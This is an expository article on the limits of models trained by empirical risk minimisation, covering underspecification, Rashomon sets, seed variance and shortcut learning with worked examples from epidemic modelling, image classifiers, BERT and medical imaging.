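# Underspecification, shortcut learning and missing causal representations as limits of models trained by empirical risk minimisation

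## What does empirical risk minimisation guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a set of candidate models, the one with the smallest average error on a sample of training data. Most neural networks are trained this way, from classifiers that read X-ray scans to the language models behind chatbots. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match the examples. The theory of ERM guarantees that, given enough examples, a model that does well on them will also do well, on average, on further examples of the same kind. Many known failures of neural networks occur where this guarantee no longer applies.

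### Risk and its sample average

The vocabulary comes from statistical learning theory. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a short paper from the early 1990s, describes learning with three components. A generator draws inputs independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. A supervisor attaches an output to each input, again according to a fixed and unknown distribution. A learning machine has a set of functions at its disposal, and the task is to pick the function that best approximates the supervisor. A loss function puts a number on each mistake: for a classifier it might be 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity one would like to make small is the true risk,

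R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)],

which is the average loss of the model f over everything the generator and the supervisor could produce. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. One can compute the empirical risk, the same average taken over the n examples in hand:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

ERM minimises the empirical risk in the hope that the expected risk will be small too. Vapnik points out that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of ERM. Statisticians therefore used it long before anyone trained a neural network.

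For a network no formula yields the best parameters, and engineers approach them by gradient descent. They start from random parameters θ, compute the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), take a small step the opposite way, and repeat:

θ ← θ − (step size) × ∇R̂(θ).

In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The process ends at parameters with a low loss, though not provably the lowest. Which parameters it reaches depends on the starting point, the order of the batches and the step size.

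A low empirical risk could of course be luck. A rich enough set of functions will contain some that happen to fit any sample. Vapnik's condition for ERM to work is that the gap between empirical and true risk must shrink to zero for all the functions in the set at once. For two-class problems the speed at which it shrinks depends on the set's VC dimension h, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With n examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

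true error < training error + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln δ] / n ).

A linear rule over ten input features has h = 11. With δ = 0.05, the added term is 68 percentage points for a hundred examples, which is too large to be useful. It falls to about 10 points for ten thousand examples and 1.2 points for a million.

Modern networks have too many parameters for this kind of bound to be of much use. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, note that the classical bounds don't explain the success of deep learning, where networks fit their training data almost perfectly and still usually predict well on new data. Practitioners therefore measure the true risk instead of deriving it.

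### What a held-out test certifies

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) summarises the standard workflow, which begins with a random split of the data. The engineer picks an architecture and trains it on one part by minimising the empirical risk, then uses the score on the other part to refine the architecture and other settings by trial and error. A careful engineer keeps a further portion aside for a final test. Because the split is random, the test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training examples, so the test is called in-distribution or i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed).

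Such a test gives an unbiased estimate of R(f) for a finished model, however many parameters the model has. Vapnik reports a network that misread 5.1% of 2,007 handwritten and printed digits from a US postal database. If those digits are an independent sample, the standard error is about half a percentage point. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result of such a test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

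ERM's guarantee covers only aggregate performance, so a model can get every case wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the data and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. The guarantee no longer holds when the data come from a different source, such as a new hospital or a different camera. Checking performance on such data requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses examples from a different distribution than the training data. Teney and colleagues observe that ERM leaves o.o.d. performance open by definition, because the procedure uses only in-distribution data.

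A good test score also does not identify the rule a model has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy dataset of stars and moons in which the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. A model can classify these images by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller, and all three rules pass the i.i.d. test. The team trained a small network that also passed, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, which showed that it had been classifying by position.

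Empirical risk minimisation also gives no guarantee about the effects of interventions. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, written do(X = x), rather than to observe that it has the value x. A falling barometer predicts a storm, so a model that relies on barometer readings can have very low risk, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. The risk is an average over observed pairs, so a model can score well without any information about what would happen if someone moved the needle. Some applications depend on this information. D'Amour and colleagues give medical diagnostics as a field where a model has to capture causal phenomena that stay the same under intervention.

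### Why the data never pick the model alone

Even a large sample does not by itself determine the labels of inputs outside it. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no preferences among hypotheses cannot generalise at all. Suppose each input has three yes-or-no features, so that there are 8 possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them. If the learner has seen the correct labels of five inputs, eight of the 256 labellings agree with all five. For each of the three unseen inputs, four of those eight labellings give "yes" and four give "no". A learner that treats every consistent labelling as equally good can therefore only guess the label of an unseen input, however many other labels it has seen.

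A learner therefore needs something other than the data to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Mitchell called this bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). It is now called inductive bias.

The same thing happens with curves. Three functions pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2):

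| Function | Value at 0, 1, 2 | Value at 1.5 | Value at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 1, 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| absolute value of x | 0, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) | 0, 1, 2 | 1.125 | −7 |

Suppose the labels follow the first function, x, and all training and test data lie between 0 and 2. More data will soon rule out the cubic, which is wrong at 1.5. No amount of data from this range can distinguish x from its absolute value, because the two differ only below zero. Classical learning theory deals with cases like the cubic, but the absolute value is a harder case because its true risk is exactly zero.

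A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, loss and optimiser, and changing any of them can change which function training returns among those that fit the data. In the stars and moons example, the network that used position was fully connected, meaning that every pixel had its own weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have kept it from using position. So the architecture can determine whether training on the same dataset produces a position rule. Both networks would minimise the same empirical risk, which affects how much of the shortcut can be blamed on ERM itself.

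### Language models as a case of ERM

Language models can look like an exception, because nobody labels their training text. But the text supplies the labels. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its training task is to predict each token from those before it. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, derive the loss step by step. They begin with the distribution of real text and ask for the parameters that bring the model's distribution as near to it as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities, so the divergence splits into a constant plus one expected log loss for each position. Putting N stored texts in place of the unknown distribution leaves

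L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p_θ(token t of text n | the tokens before it).

This is an empirical risk in which the input is the preceding text, the label is the next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was one quarter and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. During training the model always receives the correct preceding tokens, which is called teacher forcing. Minimising L is maximum likelihood, which Vapnik had already listed as a form of ERM, and theorists analyse it as such. *Towards Understanding Multi-Round Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025), for instance, derives a sample size sufficient for next-token learning, assuming perfect ERM. The leading term of that sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerated loss.

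Language model training departs from the textbook assumptions in places. Developers filter their data, remove duplicates and adjust the mix of sources to raise benchmark scores, and Baptista and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the i.i.d. assumption. Tokens within a text also depend on one another. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) bounds the gap between empirical and population risk for one kind of dependent data, so dependence does not always rule out a guarantee. Language models also have a counterpart to the gap below zero in the curve example. Reizinger and colleagues show that prompts with zero probability under the distribution of training text add nothing to the loss, so two models with the same test loss may complete them quite differently.

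After pretraining on raw text, many pipelines use supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the same loss on a smaller set of example prompts and answers, so it is also ERM. Off-policy distillation, where a student model imitates text that a teacher model produced, is ERM too; *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) gives its loss as the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's sequences. Some methods that learn from preferences also use a fixed set of comparisons between answers.

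Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs is not ERM on a fixed dataset. The model generates an answer, a reward function scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward approximates people's preferences; in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. The prompts may come from a stored list, but the answers depend on the current parameters, so the trainer has to sample new ones at each iteration, and the distribution over which the loss is averaged shifts as the model changes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole field by where the training text comes from. Under that division, on-policy distillation belongs with reinforcement learning, because the student generates the text on which it is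 trained to move its probabilities towards the teacher's.

Reinforcement learning does not break completely with ERM, because it usually starts from a model that ERM produced and includes a penalty for moving away from it. According to *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), the theoretical optimum under such a penalty weights each answer by its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. An answer that was extremely improbable after pretraining therefore needs a very large reward, or a weak penalty, to become common.

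### Three limits and a claim about abilities

Three criticisms of models trained by ERM concern what it leaves open. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many models with equally good i.i.d. scores (the near-optimal set) but different behaviour elsewhere. Shortcut learning occurs when training produces a decision rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails o.o.d. tests that the intended solution (the rule the designers wanted) would pass. A model lacks causal representations when its internal encoding captures which things occur together but has no parts that correspond to the variables and mechanisms of the world, so the model does not predict the effects of interventions.

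The claim examined here is that these limits explain why models trained by ERM are weak at compositional generalisation, planning and creativity. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who knows "walk twice" and has just learned the verb "jump" can carry out "jump twice". Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out beforehand where they lead. Creativity is usually defined as producing things that are new and valuable.

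This is a strong claim, because ERM can leave a behaviour open without preventing it. A pipeline with a suitable inductive bias may still return a model that composes or plans well, just as the convolutional network would avoid the position rule. The weakness might also have little to do with the training objective, and come instead from an architecture that performs too little computation before each token or from a poor method of picking tokens from the model's probabilities. The claim is better supported if models with equal i.i.d. scores differ widely in one of these abilities, or if changing the objective or data improves the ability while the architecture stays the same. Evidence that the weakness persists in a model that has demonstrably learned the intended rule would weaken the claim.

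## How can models with the same test score behave differently?

Engineers who train a network several times usually treat the resulting models as interchangeable if their test scores match. D'Amour and colleagues examined whether this is safe in a 2020 preprint, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022. They call a pipeline underspecified when many functions in the model class F have about the same low risk and the pipeline could return any of them. These functions form the near-optimal set F*.

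Having many models in F* causes problems only when they give different outputs on data from another distribution. Swapping two hidden units of a network together with their weights, for instance, is harmless because it changes the parameters but none of the outputs. When the outputs do differ, i.i.d. scores cannot distinguish the intended solution from the other members of F*, even if F* includes it. Which model training produces then depends on details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

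Software researchers also use "underspecification" to describe a prompt that can be read in several ways. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a request for the maximum of a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. The correct answer under the benchmark's tests was the largest integer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind on every trial. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, coding models consistently followed a single wrong reading in 32% of the tasks. This problem involves one trained model and an unclear request, so clearer wording could fix it. Underspecification in D'Amour's sense arises during training and remains even when every input is clear.

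### An epidemic forecast with two unknowns

The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give contains no neural network. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The team generated a whole epidemic from these equations, then used gradient descent to fit β and D to the infections from the early period only. The model's equations are therefore exactly right, and only the values of β and D have to be recovered.

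Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data fix only this difference. With β = 0.5 and D = 5 the rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day. With β = 0.4 and D = 10 it is 0.4 − 0.1, which is also 0.3. The height of the peak depends on the product R₀ = βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. Dividing the second equation by the first gives, for the infected share i and the susceptible share s,

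di/ds = −1 + 1/(R₀s), and hence i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R₀,

if almost everyone is susceptible at the beginning. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R₀, and at that moment the infected share is

1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

| D (days) | β | Early growth rate | R₀ = βD | Infected share at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 | 40% |
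| 20 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 7 | 58% |

All four pairs fit the early infections about equally well. The data distinguish them only later, as the susceptible share s falls, because the growth rate is βs − 1/D. Once 1% of the population has caught the disease, the rates for the two middle rows are 0.295 and 0.296, a difference that would be too small to detect in real case counts. Once half has caught it, the rates are 0.05 and 0.10, but by then the epidemic in the second row is close to its peak.

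Every point on the curve β = 0.3 + 1/D has nearly the same loss. Gradient descent stops when it reaches this curve, and where it stops depends on the starting value of D. Varying that value produced a wide range of forecasts, some with peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside information. They use studies of how long patients carry the virus to constrain D, and data on how often people meet to constrain β.

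### Retraining with only the seed changed

Nobody can write down the near-optimal set of a deep network as a curve, so D'Amour and colleagues sample from it by training the same pipeline many times, changing one small detail, usually the seed. They confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal i.i.d. scores, then run stress tests, which check required behaviours that the i.i.d. test does not. Some stress tests compare performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others measure performance on o.o.d. data. Contrastive tests edit single inputs, for example by replacing "a man" with "a woman" in a sentence, and check whether the output changes when it should not.

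Underspecification shows up as a spread between the models' stress-test scores. If all the models did equally badly, the likely cause would be something they share, such as misleading training data. The team therefore compares the spread on the stress test with the spread of the i.i.d. scores. It also computes the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. A high correlation would mean that the models were not really equal, and that choosing the one with the best i.i.d. score would have found the most robust one. The team also checks that the spread reflects systematic differences between models rather than chance variation from a small test set.

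The image experiments used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and two classifiers. The first was ResNet-50, with 50 copies trained from scratch. The second was the larger Big Transfer model (BiT), with 30 copies fine-tuned from a single checkpoint that Google had pretrained on a far bigger collection. The stress tests were distorted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

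| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varies about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Chance can't explain this, because independent errors on 50,000 test images at an accuracy near 20% would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. I.i.d. accuracy also didn't reliably predict which copies were most accurate on the distorted images. The spread is much smaller on brightness and ObjectNet, and for BiT the ObjectNet score somewhat follows the i.i.d. score, with a rank correlation of 0.47. So a training pipeline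 can constrain one behaviour fairly well while barely constraining another.

In the language experiments, models with similar test scores also differed in how much they relied on a gender stereotype. The team pretrained a 340-million-parameter version of the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five 20 times, which gave 100 models. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, the team compared how similar a model rated "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to "a doctor is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the gaps between the two ratings with the actual percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although all of them matched human similarity scores about equally well (0.87 to 0.90). On a second task,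 identifying who a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The rank correlations between accuracy and gender reliance were 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second, so a developer would have gained little or no accuracy by accepting a stronger stereotype.

The researchers also fine-tuned 100 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their i.i.d. accuracy ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. One stress test, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share most of their words even though one doesn't follow from the other. Accuracy on HANS had almost no correlation with i.i.d. accuracy (rank correlation 0.07). For sentences with spelling mistakes, the correlation was about 0.4. Both pretraining and fine-tuning affected how the models behaved. Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to resemble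 one another, so a flaw can enter before any developer downloads the pretrained model.

### The same effect in medicine and genetics

Medical models offer a harder test, because a hospital has to use one model on patients its developers never saw. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, leaving one type of camera out of training. The copies' performance varied more on that camera than on the ordinary test set, and a statistical test that allowed for the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the copies also produced closely matching probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied within skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of the variation,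 and the team describe the one apparent exception as exploratory.

Another experiment used hospital records from 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury. Doctors order blood tests at particular hours and in particular combinations, and these habits correlate with risk but are not part of the patient's physiology. The team shifted the recorded times and deleted the blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Fifteen recurrent networks with similar i.i.d. scores got worse by different amounts on the altered records. In two networks that differed only in random seed, most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or at different times. A preliminary run without time stamps reached the same i.i.d. performance, so the networks did not need them to score as well as they did.

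Underspecification can occur without a neural network or a random seed. A polygenic risk score is a weighted sum of genetic variants that predicts a trait. Many variants lie close together on the genome and are inherited as a group, so geneticists keep one representative of each group, and their choice barely affects i.i.d. test performance. D'Amour and colleagues used data from British volunteers in the UK Biobank to build 1,000 such scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives. The scores did about equally well on British test subjects, but their errors varied far more widely on non-British subjects. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135, probably because a variant that is inherited with the causal one in one population may not be in another.

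A theoretical result also shows such differences in a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed. As the network and the data grow, models from any two independent draws of these weights have the same i.i.d. risk, but their functions are nearly as different as that risk allows. For each model, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error but barely affects a model from an independent draw. Because the shift is chosen to hurt one particular model, the result proves that hidden differences exist but doesn't estimate how often ordinary data would expose them.

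### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians had described this situation before deep learning. Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, give the definition that later work settled on. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

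R_ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε },

where L(f) is the loss on held-out data and L* is the lowest loss in the class. D'Amour's near-optimal set follows the same idea but includes only models that the pipeline can actually reach. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, tie the two concepts together and also use the Rashomon ratio, the share of the whole class that belongs to the Rashomon set.

Models in a Rashomon set can disagree even on i.i.d. inputs, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, two models that each get a yes-or-no diagnosis wrong for 10 of 100 patients both score 90%. They agree on every patient if they misdiagnose the same ten, but disagree on 20 if their errors have no patient in common. The usual measure, ambiguity, is the share of test inputs on which at least two models in the set give different answers.

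A smaller Rashomon set can contain more disagreement than a larger one. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the initial weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the initial weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets, because accuracies spread out and fewer models came within ε of the best. Yet the models in those smaller sets often disagreed more. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor measure of how much the differences between its models matter.

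In medicine, such disagreement means that a patient's diagnosis can depend on a random seed. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound and other medical images. Within each group of 50, only the starting weights of the last layer differed. The share of images on which the 50 did not all agree was 1.2% for one network type on blood cells and 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Both figures would rise with more models, because one differing prediction is enough to count an image as unstable. The models may also not all be equally valid. In the main experiment, statistical tests found only two of the 1,000 models to be different from the best in their group, but on breast ultrasound the accuracies of one network type differed by up to 16 points. A larger test set might have shown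 that some of those models were plainly worse.

### Is the variation between seeds too small to matter?

Repeated runs of a well-tuned pipeline have almost identical accuracy. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, changing only the random seed. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. He then split the test set in half and found that the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The apparent differences in quality were therefore nearly all luck, and he estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.033 points.

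These results fit predictive multiplicity, because Jordan also found that networks make their errors almost independently. One test image was classified correctly by 36% of the networks and another by 61%, and success on the first barely predicted success on the second. Over 10,000 images these differences cancel out, so the total score stays about the same while the individual answers change from network to network.

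Accuracy also becomes less stable across runs when the test data change. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers whose true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test distribution. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings, the standard deviation was 0.257 points. With that much variation, one would expect a group of 50 runs to contain two networks more than a percentage point apart. This gap is still modest, and far smaller than the one D'Amour and colleagues found for pixelated images. Seed variation thus ranges from negligible to large depending on the stress test, and the i.i.d. score does not indicate how large it will be.

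Jordan's work also bears on a recent warning about research papers. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, asked how often a paper on medical imaging would wrongly conclude that method A beats method B. For methods that outline organs or tumours, they add a variance term for the seed of each method:

SE² = SE²(test set) + δ_A² + δ_B².

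If each δ is one percentage point, the seeds alone contribute a standard error of 1.4 points, which a larger test set cannot reduce. A one-point lead would then be false about one time in four. Simulations by Sanchez and colleagues suggest that a lead must exceed three points before readers can trust it. This threshold is probably too strict, because they took their δ from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and Jordan proved that the spread on a finite test set overstates, on average, the spread in true accuracy. Some of the same noise may therefore enter the formula twice. Sanchez and colleagues expect the variability to fall with larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients. They also apply the word "underspecification" to differences in the ordinary test score, which D'Amour's definition holds fixed.

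Lockfisch and colleagues found that a larger network made independent runs agree more often mainly where it also made them more accurate. This fits a known relationship: for well-calibrated networks, the rate at which two independent runs disagree is roughly equal to their error rate, so more accurate networks should disagree less. The study compared two sizes of one architecture, with 5.3 and 19.5 million parameters. On retinal scans, the larger size raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of stable images, those on which all runs agreed, rose by 9.9 points. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose by 4.4 points and the share of stable images by 12.8. For blood cells, CT scans and X-rays, both measures changed by less than a point. Even then, 5% of the X-rays switched between stable and unstable, so the disagreements affected partly different patients.

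However, models that agree more on ordinary images don't always agree more on stress tests. Two BiT copies disagreed on 6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 16% for two copies of the smaller ResNet-50. But on images with changed contrast, accuracy varied more among the BiT copies, with a spread of 1.9 points against 0.8, even though all the BiT copies started from the same pretrained checkpoint. Fine-tuning can also be less stable for larger models. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each and estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.21 points for the smaller and 2.08 for the larger. A developer can detect this instability with an ordinary validation set, but such a set doesn't help with the gender correlations or the new camera.

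Two training runs that start from almost the same weights can still produce models that behave differently. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) measures how often two networks give different answers as their starting points move closer together, and reports irreproducibility across scales in both predictions and weights. Fixing the seed can make a run repeatable, but it gives no reason to prefer the resulting model over other near-optimal ones.

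The seed is only one of the arbitrary choices in a pipeline. D'Amour and colleagues say their method therefore underestimates the problem, and they conjecture that changing the optimiser, batch size or step size would reveal a much larger set of near-optimal models. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues have since tested the effect of the optimiser in *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), training four kinds of network with three optimisers each to forecast how much the prices of S&P 500 shares would fluctuate the next day. They evaluated the networks on 564,795 held-out observations. Of the 66 possible pairs of these twelve combinations, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference in average error. This does not establish that the errors were equal. When the team tested for equality directly, no pairs passed at the strictest tolerance and 45 passed at the loosest.

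They then gave the optimisers the same starting weights and data order to remove random differences between the runs. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimisers' forecasts were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than forecasts from repeated runs of either one alone. The optimisers' forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. An investor would notice the difference, because when the team built portfolios from shares ranked by predicted volatility, the amount of buying and selling varied by up to 58% between portfolios with comparable risk-adjusted returns before trading costs.

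## Why do networks settle on shortcuts?

Random seeds explain why copies of a network disagree, but not why, in many experiments, every copy learns the same unintended rule. For that to happen, an unintended rule must work on the training data, and training must reach it before the intended rule or instead of it.

### Four kinds of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. The table applies their taxonomy to the stars and moons example, where a shape's position in the training images was enough to predict its label.

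| Kind of rule | Training data | I.i.d. test | O.o.d. test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | answer "star" whenever a pixel is white |
| Overfitting solution | passes | fails | fails | memorise every training image |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | go by position |
| Intended solution | passes | passes | passes | go by shape |

Whether a test exposes a shortcut depends on what the test changes. Moving the shapes to other corners breaks the position rule. Randomising their size breaks a rule that counts white pixels, but the position rule still works. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network with a shortcut does generalise, but in an unintended direction. For example, the position rule would label a white square in the top right corner a star.

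### The opportunity and the preference

*Shortcuts*, a plain-language article in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, concludes that there is no reason to expect a network trained on the stars and moons to rely on position rather than shape, or the reverse.

If the shapes are white on a black background, however, a fully connected network can separate the classes by position with much smaller changes to its weights than by pixel count or shape. Suppose every pixel in the top right and bottom left quarters has the weight +1, and every other pixel −1. The weighted sum is then positive for every star and negative for every moon. If a star has 300 white pixels and a moon 200, the sums are +300 and −200, which are 500 apart. Counting white pixels is also a linear rule, with the weight +1 everywhere, but its sums are 300 and 200, only 100 apart. Recognising a shape wherever it appears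 takes a non-linear function.

In other datasets the shortcut is the more accurate rule on the training data, so a network needs no such preference to learn it. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits labelled by whether the digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Its colour agrees with the label in 90% of one set of training images and 80% of another, so any learner that minimises the risk has to use colour. In the test images, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, report a test accuracy of 23.7% for a network trained by ERM, against 73.0% for one trained on grey images. A better optimiser would not help, because the rule with the lowest training risk relies on colour.

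ERM itself causes a network to rely on a shortcut when the shortcut improves accuracy. It is less obviously the cause when the intended feature already determines the label, since the shortcut then brings no gain in accuracy.

### A derivation with two features

Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the log loss, is simple enough to work through by hand. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each input be (y, ky) with k greater than 1. Either feature alone determines the label, and the two differ only in size. Suppose the designers want the model to use the smaller one.

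The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the sign of the result. Multiplying this sum by the correct label gives the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Here it is the same for every example:

m = w₁ + kw₂.

The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and each step of gradient descent adds

(step size) × 1/(1 + eᵐ) × (1, k)

to the weights. The fraction shrinks as training proceeds, but the direction (1, k) never changes. Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form c(1, k), with c growing. The small feature contributes c to the margin, and the large one contributes k × kc = k²c.

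With k = 3, the large feature supplies nine tenths of the margin. One step of size 1 gives the weights (0.5, 1.5) and a margin of 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007. If the large feature is then reversed, so that the input is (y, −3y), the margin becomes 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 and the model is wrong on every such example. With weights (c, 3c), the margin on reversed examples is −8c, so more training increases c and makes the model more confidently wrong.

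The weights (5, 0) would have produced the same training loss and classified every reversed example correctly. Increasing the first weight alone would also drive the loss to zero. Gradient descent instead reaches (0.5, 1.5) because that is the closest point to its start at zero with a margin of 5. The distance is 1.6, compared with 5 for the weights that use only the small feature.

Rescaling both features to the same size removes this advantage, but repeating a feature has the same effect as making it larger. Nine copies of a feature of size 1 contribute 9c in total, compared with c for a feature that occurs once. A background that fills much of a photograph is repeated in roughly this way.

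### What if some training examples contradict the shortcut?

The derivation assumes that the two features always agree in training. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that if the features disagree on a few training examples, the classifier with the widest margin in the two-feature problem no longer uses the large feature at all.

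Suppose 10% of the examples have the large feature reversed. The first step, again of size 1, gives the weights (0.5, 1.2). Ordinary examples now have a margin of 4.1 and reversed ones a margin of −3.1. Because the ordinary examples are already well classified, they hardly affect the next step. The reversed ones account for 87% of the total weight the gradient gives to examples, and the large feature starts to lose influence. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that the same mechanism operates in neural networks. Once a shortcut can reduce the loss no further, the minority of examples that contradict it can dominate the gradient, at least in capable models.

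This correction can fail when inputs have many more than two features, as real inputs do. When Nagarajan and colleagues added an artificial background feature to handwritten digits, accuracy with the background reversed fell steadily as the correlation between background and label in the training data rose. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain how this can happen. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature always equalled the label, another was ten times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were noise. The model reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the large feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

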